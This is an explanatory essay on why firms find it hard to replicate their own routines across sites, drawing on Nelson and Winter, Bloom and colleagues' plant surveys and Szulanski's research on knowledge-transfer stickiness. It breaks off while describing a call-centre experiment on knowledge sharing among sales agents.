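# Why firms struggle to copy their own routines, and how copying AI models differs

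## What does it mean for a firm to copy a routine?

Much of what a firm can do exists as routines. A routine is a repeated, coordinated way of doing a task that involves several people and often equipment. Assembly lines, bank back offices and fast-food counters all run on routines. When a routine earns money in one place, managers usually want to use it in others. Business scholars use the term "replication" for a firm's copying of its own routine at another of its sites.

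Firms often fail to replicate their own practices, even though they own them, no patent stands in the way, and the people who run the original are on the payroll and can answer questions. Researchers call the difficulty of moving a practice between units of one firm stickiness, and for a long time economic theory did not account for it. One axiom of the standard theory of production holds that doubling every input exactly doubles the output, so two identical plants with identical workers make twice what one plant makes. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) replied that this is close to a tautology, because identical plants perform identically by definition and the hard part is building the second one. They pointed instead to an account by the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had watched a new imported machine for blowing electric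 lamp bulbs in Hungary. For a year it failed to produce a single flawless bulb, while its exact counterpart was running successfully in Germany. This is only one anecdote, and the two machines may not have belonged to the same firm, but it shows that the same hardware can produce very different results.

### A second restaurant

Suppose a restaurant does well and its owner opens another across town with the same recipes, suppliers, floor plan and make of oven. The routine the owner hopes to copy is how the cooks, waiters and dishwasher work together throughout the evening's service so that four hot plates reach a table at the same time. The first restaurant, which is still open, is the template, the working original that the owner copies and checks the second restaurant against. Fidelity is how closely the second restaurant matches the template.

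The first kitchen relies partly on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but cannot fully write down. The head cook takes the fish off the heat when it looks right. A waiter glances at the kitchen and holds back the next order. Even if they tried honestly to explain how they do this, they would leave something out.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Polanyi, whose example was swimming. Swimmers stay afloat largely by never fully emptying their lungs and by filling them more than usual, and most don't know they do this. Nelson and Winter add the example of landing an aeroplane. A student pilot can memorise a good description of the procedure in minutes and still be unable to land. But Nelson and Winter treat tacitness as a matter of degree. Words probably teach algebra better than carpentry, and carpentry better than gymnastics. In emergencies, people on the ground have talked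 untrained passengers through a landing by radio. So some knowledge stays tacit only because nobody has had a strong enough reason to put it into words, and a firm that badly wants to copy a routine may be able to write down more of it than it has so far.

### Where a firm keeps what it knows

Nelson and Winter argued that most of a firm's operating knowledge resides in its routines. Each member of an organisation can do a range of tasks, but must also know which to do and when. They take their cues from messages such as an order slip, a bell, the clock, or a half-finished product arriving at the bench. Reading these messages takes local knowledge, because every workplace has its own dialect, in which "promptly" or "too hot" has a meaning that a newcomer would not guess. The usefulness of one person's knowledge also depends on what others know. For example, a hand signal for lowering a crane's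 hook a little is useless unless the operator can read it.

A firm can have all the inputs and instructions for production and still be unable to produce anything, because its members must also be able to coordinate. They develop this ability by working together and maintain it by continuing to do so. In Nelson and Winter's phrase, organisations "remember by doing". Nobody needs to understand the whole operation, and in a large organisation nobody does, so the owner of a successful plant has no complete record of how it works to send to the next one.

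A routine also depends on a kind of truce among people who want different things. The truce covers how much work each person does, how often the boss checks and which rules everyone ignores, and hardly any of it is explicit. It is specific to the people who reached it, and Nelson and Winter doubt that any personnel department could hire a second group who would reach the same one.

Nelson and Winter borrowed from biology the idea that routines play a role in firms something like that of genes in organisms. Routines last, carry information about how to do things, and pass from one period to the next and from one plant to another. They also mutate. When the only employee who knows some part of the work leaves without warning, the successor has to piece the job together from whatever clues remain, and the result is rarely the same job. Like biologists, Nelson and Winter expect undirected changes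 to do harm on average, because when many parts depend on one another, a random change to one seldom helps the whole. So even a single site has to keep copying its routines from old staff to new in order to stay the same.

Evolution by selection requires that members of a population vary, that they pass their traits on to their successors (inheritance), and that some leave more successors than others because of those traits (differential reproduction). Firms vary, and profitable ones tend to expand, but inheritance is doubtful because little of what made a routine succeed will survive if the routine changes a good deal with every copy. By contrast, an AI model's weights, the numbers set in training that largely determine what the model does, are stored in files that anyone with access can copy like any others.

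The gene analogy has critics, including some sympathetic ones. In *The Concept of a Routine*, Hodgson (2004) objects that Nelson and Winter used one word for both a pattern of behaviour and the capacity that produces it. He reserves "routine" for the stored capacity, which a firm keeps even when it is closed for the night. The capacity produces the behaviour roughly as a computer program produces its output. The distinction matters for copying because a rival that filmed a restaurant's entire evening service would record the behaviour without acquiring the capacity. Hodgson also quotes Winter's 1990 admission that the theory had remained vague about how routines are inherited, which is a large gap in a theory that compares routines to genes.

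Hodgson retells a story that suggests how such inheritance can work. An expert studying film of motorised artillery crews in the Second World War noticed that they paused for three seconds just before firing. Nobody could explain the pause until an old soldier saw the film and recognised it as the moment when crews used to hold the horses. The horses were gone, but new crews had kept learning the pause along with the rest of the routine. People who copy a routine faithfully without knowing what each step is for will preserve the useless steps as well as the vital ones.

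### Replication and imitation

Nelson and Winter argue that a firm can copy a system no single person understands by copying it one role at a time. For each job that requires some knowledge found nowhere else, a newcomer watches or trains with the person who does it now, or that person moves to the new site and leaves a trained successor behind. Nobody has to redesign the coordination, because the roles fitted together in the original and will fit together in the copy if each newcomer has learned the role accurately enough.

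Moving a few experienced people to the new site helps a great deal. One good cook from the first restaurant saves the second a lot of learning, and the first hardly suffers because it already copes with occasional absences. Each further transfer saves the new kitchen less. Money may not remove some of the remaining obstacles. People who do a job superbly can be poor at teaching it, and others would rather not reveal how easy their work is or which shortcuts they take. Nelson and Winter conclude that the routine will mutate somewhat as it is transferred. They do not think this always matters, since the owner wants a second plant that works about as well as the first, even if some details differ.

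Winter (1995), in *Four Rs of Profitability*, says more bluntly that a firm that aims at exact replication will never fully achieve it. He also considers letting the new site learn the business from scratch, as the old one did. This nearly always costs more and produces a different routine, so the old site's profits are no guide to the new site's.

Imitation is an attempt by a different firm to reproduce a routine without access to the original. When something goes wrong in the second restaurant, the owner can go back to the first and look, but an imitator has to solve the problem independently, so its version drifts further from the original with each problem solved. How much this matters varies widely. If a product is a new combination of standard parts, a competitor may learn enough by taking one apart. At the other extreme, a routine may depend on so much tacit knowledge that even its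 owner struggles to replicate it. Between these extremes, imitators copy what they can, as the owner would, and invent the rest. A common tactic is to hire away the employees the owner would have sent to open a new site.

Barnard and Levin (2013), in *Intermediate Learning and the (Re)creation of Knowledge*, found a similar mixture when they studied four firms introducing the same routine. Imitation combined elements of innovation and replication, including the use of templates. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that having a template can be a matter of degree, whereas Nelson and Winter's definitions make it seem all or nothing.

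Winter's advice to a successful firm is to "copy yourself before others copy you". A firm copying itself has a head start over imitators, but a smaller one than owning the original would suggest, because on Winter's account it faces milder versions of the same problems. Bengtsson and Lindkvist, in *Replication*, draw on the strategy researcher Rivkin to point out that a manual clear enough for any new manager to follow is also clear enough for a competitor, while a business too intricate for competitors to work out may also be too intricate for the firm's own people.

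### Finding the model, then freezing it

Some firms, such as McDonald's, make replication their whole strategy, opening many similar outlets that sell the same product or service. *Replication as Strategy* (Winter and Szulanski, 2001) puts the number of industries with such firms at more than 60. Scholars of organisations had neglected these firms, so most accounts treated replication as little more than exploiting a simple formula.

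Winter and Szulanski think this leaves out the hard part. In their account, a replicator begins with exploration, in which it creates and refines its business model. The restaurant owner changes the menu, the layout and the staffing, perhaps over several sites, and keeps asking whether the model is ready to copy. In the next phase, exploitation, the firm stabilises the model and reproduces it on a large scale. A central organisation has to manage the move between the two phases, because an owner who stabilises the model too early will reproduce its faults in every new outlet.

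During exploration, the firm is looking for what Winter and Szulanski call the Arrow core, the knowledge of which features of the business are worth copying. The name refers to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who analysed information as a good that is expensive to create but almost free to reproduce. Using it in one place leaves just as much of it for use in another. A template is an actual restaurant with everything in it, including incidental details such as the view. The Arrow core is the much smaller body of knowledge that would make a restaurant succeed somewhere else, and a firm that had all of it could apply it to the hundredth outlet as well as to the second.

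No firm completely possesses the core it is trying to copy. As Bengtsson and Lindkvist explain, outlets sit in different surroundings, so the same core gives different results in different places, and a record of success does not show which features were responsible for it. A restaurant's success might come from its short menu, its open kitchen or its corner by the station. Much of the core is also tacit, contained in routines that nobody has analysed. Winter had placed skilled teams halfway between pure information in Arrow's sense and ordinary inputs such as labour hours. Like information, they cost a lot to create the first time, but every new site needs its own trained team, and the cost of the next team never falls to almost nothing.

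Because the firm can't be sure what is in the core, Winter and Szulanski propose that it should begin by copying the template exactly, including the features that look pointless, rather than trying to improve it along the way. According to Bengtsson and Lindkvist, Winter and Szulanski based this hypothesis on three earlier studies. The reasoning is sound up to a point, since a firm that doesn't know which parts matter can't safely choose which to drop.

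Bengtsson and Lindkvist accept that much but object to the speed. Winter and Szulanski want a firm to replicate quickly so that it reaches a large market before its imitators do. But much of the knowledge it has to transfer is tacit, and people usually pass on tacit knowledge slowly, by working face to face for long periods. A chain that opens fifty restaurants in a year cannot put its first head cook in all of them. If it slows down to teach properly, it needs some other protection from competitors in the meantime. The danger of imitation may also grow as the chain matures, because by then it employs many people who have spent years inside a successful outlet and could take a job with a rival.

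## How much do sites of the same firm differ?

If a routine loses something each time a firm copies it, sites meant to run alike should perform differently, and researchers who have compared such sites have often found large gaps. Chew, Bresnahan and Clark (1990) ranked 40 operating units in the commercial food division of a large American corporation. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) report in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* that the top unit was twice as productive as the bottom one. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, mentions finding 2:1 gaps rather often between otherwise comparable units, and gaps of up to 10:1. Robert Camp, a benchmarking specialist at Xerox, told Szulanski that gaps of 200 to 300 percent were typical when companies compared their own units.

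These figures show that large gaps exist inside firms, but they don't show how common the gaps are or how much of them comes from failed copying. The best and worst of 40 units are extremes, and a typical pair will differ by much less. Chew and colleagues measured productivity by revenue, so a unit that can charge higher prices, perhaps because it has few competitors nearby, will look more productive even if its staff work the same way as everyone else's. Szulanski gives the ratios in a footnote, without the data behind them.

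### A survey of American factories

To measure ordinary differences as well as extreme ones, Bloom and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015. Each survey covered about 35,000 plants. The law required plants to reply, and roughly three-quarters did.

At each plant in the survey, the plant manager or another senior person answered 16 questions about how the plant monitored production, set targets, and rewarded, promoted or dismissed staff. One question was how often the plant tracked its performance indicators, with answers ranging from never to hourly or more often. Another was what managers' promotions were based on, with answers ranging from mainly factors such as tenure or family connections to solely performance and ability. Bloom and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 and averaged each plant's 16 scores into a measure they call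 structured management. The average plant scored about 0.62. About 18 percent of plants scored at least 0.75, and 27 percent below 0.5.

Some of this spread is simply error. One manager rushes through the form and another boasts, and such mistakes make sister plants look different even if the firm runs them identically. Bloom and colleagues were able to measure the error thanks to an administrative blunder. In 2010 the Census Bureau sent reminders to some plants that had already replied, and at about 500 of them a second person filled in the form independently. If the two people's errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores equals the share of the variation that is real:

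correlation = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The correlation was about 0.55, so about 45 percent of the variation in scores was error. The figure was similar, 49 percent, in an earlier survey that used repeated telephone interviews.

Bloom and colleagues then looked at the 16,500 plants whose firms had at least two plants in the 2010 survey. After excluding measurement error, they found that differences between firms accounted for 58 percent of the variation in how plants were run, and differences between plants of the same firm accounted for the other 42 percent.

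The within-firm share grows with the number of plants, from under 10 percent for firms with two plants to about 60 percent for firms with 50 to 74 and about 65 percent for firms with 150 or more. Part of this difference may come from who answered. The respondents included chief executives and finance chiefs, and one person answering for both plants of a small firm would probably describe them alike.

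Large firms also have more varied plants. A company that owns a sawmill in one state and a furniture factory in another has no reason to manage them identically. When Bloom and colleagues removed the differences that went with a plant's industry and location, the within-firm share fell from 42 percent to 19 percent. Among firms with ten or more plants, it no longer clearly rose with size. In terms of the raw scores, this works out as follows:

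| Source of variation in management scores | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Survey error | 45% |
| Differences between firms | 32% |
| Industry and location, within firms | 13% |
| Other differences between plants of one firm | 10% |

More than half of the apparent variation within firms could therefore have causes other than failed copying, such as local law. In 2012 Michigan and Indiana introduced right-to-work laws, which forbid agreements that make workers join or pay a union. By 2015, plants there had moved slightly further than plants in neighbouring states towards tying pay, promotion and dismissal to performance, by 0.013 on the 0-to-1 scale. Their monitoring and targets had not changed. A firm with plants on both sides of the state line could have ended up with different practices without having failed to copy anything.

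The 19 percent that remains is a better guide to how much failed copying might explain, but it could be too high, because two plants in the same industry and city can still differ in their exact products, the age of their machines and the skills of their workers. It could also be too low. Distance may make copying harder, because experienced people visit a remote plant less often, and adjusting for location removes that effect too.

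Other results from the same survey suggest that firms do have trouble installing their practices where they want them. Management varied more within firms where more plants had recently changed owners, and firms seemed to need at least three years to significantly change the management of a plant they acquired. Some buyers may have been in no hurry, but three years is a long time for a firm whose practices already work at another plant.

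Firms also tended to close their worse-managed plants. Among plants of the same firm, one that scored a standard deviation (0.17 points) lower was about 5 percentage points more likely to close within five years. About 12 percent of all plants closed in that time. Across the whole sample, the same difference in score went with a smaller increase, of about 3 percentage points. Bloom and colleagues suggest that a head office can close a plant fairly easily by moving its equipment and jobs to another, and that improving the management of a plant it keeps may be harder. If so, some firms close weak plants because they can't get them to copy the strong ones.

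Differences in these scores don't imply gaps as large as the food company's 2:1 gap. Within one firm in one year, a plant with a score one standard deviation higher produced only about 1.3 percent more per worker, after allowing for its capital, materials, number of workers and their education. Survey error pulls that estimate down, but even several times 1.3 percent is far less than a doubling. A manager's truthful report that the plant tracks its output every hour tells us little about how well the people on a shift work together.

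### Comparing like with like

A stricter test compares sites that do the same job. Hayes and Clark (1985), in *Explaining Observed Productivity Differentials Between Plants*, studied 12 factories belonging to three companies. They report that factories of the same company often differ widely in productivity and profitability, even when they make essentially the same products in the same way. Comparing such factories controls for product differences much better than comparing factories that share an industry code. But 12 factories is a small sample, and their workers and local markets may still differ.

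Researchers can get around some of this by following the same sites over time. A good location may explain a store's consistently low costs, but it can't easily explain a drop in costs just after a sister store gains experience. An experiment is better still, because plants chosen at random to receive a new practice should not differ systematically from the others beforehand. Both designs also test copying more directly than comparing sites at a single point in time, because they show whether a practice acquired at one site later appears at another.

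### Does what one site learns reach the others?

Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. All were franchises of the same corporation, but ten franchisees owned them. As the stores gained experience, their production cost per unit fell significantly. What one store learned carried over to other stores with the same owner but not to stores with different owners.

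These stores shared a brand and a region, so differences in product or in the local economy are unlikely to explain why knowledge stopped at the boundary between owners. Something else that an owner's stores had in common, such as a capable supervisor, might still look like knowledge passing between them. If the result is right, owners with several stores did manage to spread what they learned, which is partly encouraging for replication. The corporation behind all 36 stores had good reason to want that knowledge to spread across the whole network, but apparently it did not. However, franchisees are separate businesses, so the barrier was between firms that shared a brand.

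Good management practices may spread mainly through people who change jobs. Bloom and colleagues compared counties that had won a large new plant with counties that had narrowly lost one. Existing factories in the winning counties became better managed, but only in industries that often exchanged managers with the new plant's industry. This fits Nelson and Winter's view that firms copy routines largely by moving or training the people who perform them.

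However, practices do not always spread between parts of the same firm. Szulanski cites reports from the early 1990s that General Motors had great difficulty moving manufacturing practices between its divisions. IBM had limited success spreading redesigned logistics and hardware design processes between its business units. These are brief mentions of two very large companies, and it is unclear from them whether the receiving divisions tried and failed or never seriously tried.

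In a randomised experiment in India between 2008 and 2010, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues worked with a global consulting company to improve management at firms that wove cotton fabric. The experiment covered 28 plants belonging to 17 firms. The firms had 270 employees on average, and the median firm had two plants. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, the plants that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants.

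Few of the practices had spread between firms, but many had spread within them, from the experimental plants to plants that had not taken part, according to the 2018 working paper. The firms' other plants eventually used about as many of the good practices as the plants that had received the help, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab. So firms can copy useful practices between their own sites, at least when they have several years to do it.

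The same may not happen in a large chain. The helped plants had abandoned many of the practices by then, so the other plants may have caught up with plants that were slipping back. Firms with two plants are also probably the easiest case, since one director can supervise both. In the American survey, too, these firms showed very little internal variation.

### Does it last?

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues found that two of the most common reasons the Indian plants dropped practices were that managers had left and that directors had too little time. Both can happen after a routine has been copied correctly. Two sites could start with identical routines and later differ because one lost the person who kept a practice going, and a researcher who arrived years later would find the same gap as if the copying had failed at the start.

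Researchers call the loss of a firm's accumulated production experience organisational forgetting. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, set out the usual way to model it:

E(t) = λ × E(t − 1) + q(t)

Here E(t) is the firm's stock of useful experience in period t, q(t) is the experience it gains in that period, and λ is the fraction of the old stock that survives each period. If λ is 1, the firm forgets nothing. If λ were 0.9 a week, a store closed for ten weeks would reopen with about 35 percent of its former experience. Darr, Argote and Epple found that knowledge in the pizza stores depreciated rapidly, so a store had to keep producing and learning to hold its costs down.

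But researchers estimate λ from output or costs, and other changes can look like forgetting. A shipyard that switches to an unfamiliar ship, for example, will slow down for a while even if it has forgotten nothing. The best-known dispute concerns the American yards that built Liberty ships, a type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Thompson (2007), in *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?*, used original records from the National Archives and accounted for changes in what the yards were building. The new estimates of forgetting were much lower than the earlier ones and may well be zero. A pizza store's menu probably changes less than a shipyard's orders, so this objection is weaker for pizza stores, but it is a good reason not to apply one rate of forgetting to every firm.

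Losses from forgetting also appear fairly modest among car suppliers. Agrawal and Muthulingam studied more than 2,700 quality improvement initiatives at 295 suppliers of one car maker and found that forgetting affected 16 percent of the quality gains, according to the University of Illinois.

Staff turnover is an obvious possible cause of forgetting in organisations, but this has been hard to prove. López and Suñé report in *Turnover-induced Forgetting* that Darr and colleagues thought turnover might explain the forgetting in the pizza stores but could not confirm it. Most studies have data only on the whole organisation, so they must treat the experience of people who left as equal to that of people who stayed. David and Brachet used records of individual paramedics on ambulance runs for injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005 to separate the skills that paramedics lost while still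 employed from the experience that companies lost when newcomers replaced veterans. Both contributed to forgetting, but turnover contributed twice as much as the loss of individual skills.

Ambulance companies may be an extreme case, because they struggle to keep paramedics and must send whichever crew is free and nearby. But López and Suñé found a similar effect on a production line where workers saw up salted cod. They recorded who worked each of 225 shifts while the equipment, layout and supervisors stayed essentially the same. Productivity fell when the firm hired inexperienced temporary workers for the busy season. The study covers only one production line, but so little else changed that the machines or the product are unlikely to explain the drop.

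Opening new sites can also make existing ones follow the firm's routines less closely. *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning*, a recent study of one of the largest American franchise chains, uses ten years of monthly data on thousands of outlets. The chain's area offices both opened new outlets and checked that existing ones still followed the required routines. In areas that opened outlets faster, existing outlets followed the routines less closely. The effect was weaker where the area office had already dealt with outlets that failed for this reason, and where the existing outlets were older.

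The pace of opening may not be the whole cause, because fast-growing areas may differ from slow-growing ones in other ways, such as how hard it is to find staff. The proposed explanation is that area managers have limited attention. This is plausible, since a district manager at the hamburger chain Hardee's estimated that opening one restaurant took more than half of her time for several weeks, while she was also responsible for several existing restaurants.

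## Why does good practice fail to spread inside a firm?

When a good practice doesn't spread inside a firm, managers usually blame motives. They think the people who have it won't share it because it makes them look better than their colleagues, and the people who need it dislike anything they didn't invent themselves. But William Buehler, then a senior vice president at Xerox, said of high-performing factories and offices that "it just doesn't spread. I don't know why", according to the business school INSEAD in *Breaking Down Barriers to Knowledge Transfer*.

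The remedy depends on why a practice fails to spread. A firm can pay people to cooperate if they are unwilling, but a bonus won't do much if they just don't know how. In the 1990s Szulanski surveyed eight companies to find out which barriers mattered most, and the resulting paper became one of the most cited in strategy research.

To compare the barriers, Szulanski measures stickiness by how eventful a transfer is, meaning how many problems arise that people think worth remarking on. Cost is a less suitable measure because a firm rarely knows what the same transfer would have cost had it gone smoothly, so it can't tell how much of the cost reflects difficulty. Two problems that cost the same can also be very different. The people on the spot may solve one by following a standard procedure, while the other requires senior managers who would not normally be involved. Measured by eventfulness,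 stickiness depends partly on the firm, because the same transfer would be less eventful in a company with good procedures for moving practices around.

### Four stages of a transfer

One of the practices in the survey was activity-based costing, which works out what each product costs by tracing the activities it requires, such as setting up a machine or handling an order. Suppose a company's northern factory does this well and its southern factory doesn't do it. Szulanski divides the transfer of the practice from the northern factory to the southern one into four stages, each with its own problems.

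Initiation covers everything up to the decision to go ahead. The southern factory may be losing money on small orders without realising it, while the northern factory has a method that would reveal the loss, and neither factory knows this about the other. Once somebody makes the connection, the company still has to find out whether the northern factory's results are better, how it gets them and whether the method would suit the south. This often takes months, and longer if the northern accountants can't explain what makes their system work.

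Implementation runs from the decision until the southern factory starts using the method. The northern accountants visit, southern staff go on courses, and the two factories often adapt the method to suit local needs or avoid a problem from an earlier transfer. Things go wrong if the southern factory can't spare people for training, or if it changes the method against the experts' advice.

Ramp-up begins on the first day of use and lasts until the results are satisfactory. The first cost reports come out late or wrong. A newly trained clerk resigns, and the replacement has to learn on the job. Visiting specialists can each answer questions about their own part of the system, but none understands the whole. Szulanski describes this stage as a fairly short window in which the recipient can fix unexpected problems.

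During integration, the last stage, the method becomes a habit and people stop thinking of it as new. But temporary workarounds can also become habits, or managers may begin to ask why they adopted the method. If enough difficulties accumulate, the factory may go back to its old bookkeeping.

### Nine possible barriers

Szulanski collected nine factors from earlier research that might make a transfer sticky. Two of them, causal ambiguity and the lack of a proven record, concern the practice itself. Causal ambiguity means not knowing which parts of a practice produce its results, or how. The northern factory's profits may have risen because of its cost reports, or because preparing the reports made engineers and salespeople talk to one another every month. The economists Lippman and Rumelt argued in 1982 that such ambiguity was the most likely reason a firm would fail to reproduce something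 it could already do. It can come from tacit skill, or from peculiarities of the new site that nobody fully understands. Where it is present, people can't say what went wrong even after a failure. An unproven practice has no record of success to win over doubters.

In the 1990s, Xerox's European business, Rank Xerox, tried to get its units to adopt a computer-assisted way of managing sales that built on the company's success in the United States. The blueprint combined several practices that nobody had used together before, and the attempt went so badly that the company was ready to give up. INSEAD reports that Szulanski's research pointed to a better approach, which was to get a working template running in a few pilot units first. Without a working template, a struggling unit could not tell whether the fault lay in the design or in how it was using the design.

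A good practice may fail to spread because the people who already use it lack the motivation to share it. They may fear losing a privileged position or resent the time it takes. The recipients may also doubt that these people are reliable, and so challenge their advice.

The recipient may lack motivation too, and stall or pretend to accept the practice while sabotaging it. It may also lack absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, take in and use knowledge from outside. This depends largely on what the unit already knows. Accountants who have never traced a cost to an activity won't know what to ask when the northern experts arrive. A recipient that can absorb the practice may still lack retentive capacity, the ability to keep it going through retraining and regular checks.

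The remaining two barriers concern the context of the transfer. Szulanski calls an organisation barren if it discourages transfers, for example because units lose status by admitting to problems or because managers can't easily justify a trip to another site. The other barrier is an arduous relationship between the source and recipient, one so distant that every conversation takes effort.

### What the survey found

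Szulanski looked for companies that were already trying to transfer practices and had strong reasons to do so. More than 60 expressed interest, and eight took part in the full study, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The companies were to choose only practices that required many people to coordinate, so the survey covered routines in Nelson and Winter's sense rather than individual skills.

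For each transfer, Szulanski sent one questionnaire to the source, one to the recipient and one to a third party. The 271 questionnaires returned, a response rate of 61 percent, covered 122 transfers of 38 practices. Sources returned 110, recipients 101 and third parties 60. Most items were statements about the transfer, which respondents answered on a five-point scale from "Yes!" to "No!".

The answers gave five measures of stickiness. Four of them recorded the problems at each stage, and the fifth recorded whether the transfer ran late, went over budget or disappointed the recipient. Szulanski wanted to know how these five measures, taken together, related to the nine barriers. An ordinary correlation can't show this, because it relates one quantity to one other, such as height to weight. Canonical correlation gets round the problem by boiling each group of measures down to a single score:

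stickiness score = a₁ × (initiation problems) + … + a₅ × (poor outcome)

barrier score = b₁ × (causal ambiguity) + … + b₉ × (arduous relationship)

The method then finds the weights, a₁ to a₅ and b₁ to b₉, that maximize the correlation between the two scores. The weights are comparable because all the measures are on a common scale. A barrier with a large weight contributes a lot to the score that best tracks stickiness, after allowing for the other eight barriers.

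The two scores had a correlation of 0.87, which means that they shared about 75 percent of their variation. That figure flatters the theory somewhat, since the method builds the scores to match. The nine barriers accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in the five stickiness measures themselves, which is still a lot for a survey of this kind. The weights on the barriers were as follows:

| Barrier | Weight |
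|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Barren organisation | 0.10 |
| Unproven practice | 0.09 |
| Source seems unreliable | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | −0.25 |

Szulanski classes the top three as knowledge barriers and concludes that firms fail to use what they know mainly because they don't know how, and less because they don't want to. On this view, incentives alone don't address the main problem, and a company would do better to train the units that receive practices, bring units closer together and work out why its good practices succeed.

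The negative weight at the bottom of the table is odd because it implies that transfers went more smoothly when the recipient was bad at retaining practices. Szulanski suggests that the survey was too early to measure the benefits of retention. Respondents reported on each transfer four to eight months after the first day of use, when a unit that was good at retaining practices may still have been retaining its old one. A southern factory with well-drilled bookkeepers, for example, would have more to unlearn.

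### How far to trust the result

The main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, mostly because respondents had skipped questions about delays, costs and satisfaction. Estimating 14 weights from 87 responses is risky because the best-fitting weights will partly reflect noise. Several questionnaires also described the same transfer, so there were fewer independent cases than responses. Szulanski repeated the analysis without the outcome measure, which gave him 142 usable responses. The correlation fell only slightly, to 0.84, and the same three barriers ranked highest, in the same order. The sample may be too small to estimate the other weights precisely, so the gap between 0.18 for the recipient's motivation and 0.05 for the source's may not mean much.

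The choice of transfers probably made motives look less important than they are. Szulanski asked the companies to prefer transfers that had shown signs of difficulty, but could not obtain ones they had abandoned. If the northern factory refuses to share its method at all, no transfer happens, so the study cannot include it. All eight companies had also made transferring good practice a priority. The sample will therefore contain few of the cases in which jealousy or indifference did the most damage.

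The same people rated both the difficulty of a transfer and its possible causes, on the same form. Someone who remembers the transfer as miserable may rate everything about it poorly, and this alone would raise the correlation between the two. An arduous relationship can make a transfer go badly, but the cause may also run the other way, with a bad transfer ruining a good relationship.

Some of the questionnaire's questions about stickiness are also very close to its questions about barriers. The measure of implementation problems includes whether the recipient knew what to ask the source, which is nearly what absorptive capacity means. The measure of initiation problems includes whether the source could easily explain its results, which is nearly the opposite of causal ambiguity. Part of the 0.87 therefore comes from this overlap. The overlap doesn't always favour the knowledge barriers,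 because the initiation measure also includes whether the source was reluctant to share. Szulanski did test whether the scales were distinct, and they passed.

The label "knowledge barrier" is also doubtful for arduous relationships, one of the top three barriers. Szulanski measured them with one question about how easy communication was and two about how willing each side was to collaborate, with answers ranging from seeking it actively to doing it only when there was no choice. This measure seems to capture motivation at least as much as knowledge. If arduous relationships count as a motivation barrier, the gap between knowledge and motivation barriers is much smaller, although absorptive capacity still has by far the largest weight.

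### Motives after all?

In *The Process of Knowledge Transfer*, Szulanski (2000) reanalysed the 122 transfers stage by stage and found that motivation mattered more than in the 1996 results. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online journal, motivation and the source's perceived reliability were significant barriers in each of the first three stages. Absorptive capacity was still the best predictor of trouble during implementation. But eager recipients could make ramp-up harder, for instance by refusing outside help or making unnecessary changes. This may partly explain why motivation had such a small weight in 1996, since a factor that helps at one stage and hurts at another will look unimportant when an analysis combines the stages.

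In *Factors of stickiness in transfers of know-how between MNC units*, Montazemi, Pittaway and colleagues (2012) pooled 31 datasets on multinational corporations, covering 10,432 cases, to find what was associated with a subsidiary actually using know-how from another unit. Frequent contact between the units and a shared vision of the company's goals each had a weight of 0.31, trust had a weight of 0.25, and absorptive capacity had a weight of 0.23. Together, these four factors explained 30 percent of the variation.

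This supports Szulanski on two of the three main barriers, absorptive capacity and the relationship between the units, but reverses their order. The analysis did not include causal ambiguity. It also cannot settle the dispute over motives, because Montazemi and colleagues found too little data to test the effect of pay, as they had planned. Shared goals and trust are partly matters of motive too. Montazemi and colleagues argue that a shared vision helps because it makes a source less reluctant to share.

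Individual studies disagree about whether pay affects how much know-how moves between units. As Montazemi and colleagues relate, Gupta and Govindarajan found in 2000 that how multinationals paid their subsidiaries' general managers had no significant effect. In 2008, Fey and Furu found that units shared more when their general manager's pay depended on the performance of the whole corporation. Minbaeva found the same year that units took in more know-how when performance-based pay extended to all their employees. A manager's bonus may do little to motivate the engineers and accountants who have to do the learning. That could reconcile Gupta and Govindarajan's result with Minbaeva's, but it would not explain why Fey and Furu found an effect.

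The best way to run a transfer also seems to depend on which barrier it faces. Szulanski, Ringov and Jensen (2016), in *Overcoming Stickiness*, studied 2,711 uses of transfer methods across 116 transfers of 37 practices in eight companies. Most of these transfers are probably the same ones as in the 1996 survey, because the totals are so close. Richer methods let people exchange more tacit knowledge. Working side by side, for example, should convey more of it than reading a manual. A company front-loads a transfer if it uses more of the richer methods before the decision to go ahead than during implementation.

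Front-loading made transfers easier when causal ambiguity was high and harder when the source and recipient had an arduous relationship. It makes sense for southern staff to spend time at the northern factory before committing themselves if nobody can say why its costing works. But if the two factories dislike each other, early contact may only give them more to quarrel about. A company with both problems therefore faces a dilemma over whether to front-load.

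### An experiment with sales agents

All of this evidence is correlational. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment on a related question, whether knowledge fails to pass between coworkers because those who have it won't share it or because those who need it don't ask. They worked with an American call centre that sold television, phone and internet services. The phone system assigned calls at random, so agents in the same division had the same opportunities, yet an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48 percent more revenue per call than one at the 25th.

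The experiment involved 653 agents under 52 managers in two offices. Sandvik and colleagues randomly assigned each manager's team to one of four groups, and for four weeks every agent had a randomly chosen partner from the same group. In the meetings group, partners filled in worksheets about their recent calls, asked each other for advice and wrote it down. Those who handed in their worksheets got a free lunch together. In the incentives group, pairs competed each week to improve their joint revenue per call the most, for prizes worth about $50 per agent. A third group had both the meetings and the prizes. The fourth, a control group, only had partners and saw their joint scores on screens around the office. Another 83 agents in an office 600 miles away, who didn't know about the experiment, served as a second control.

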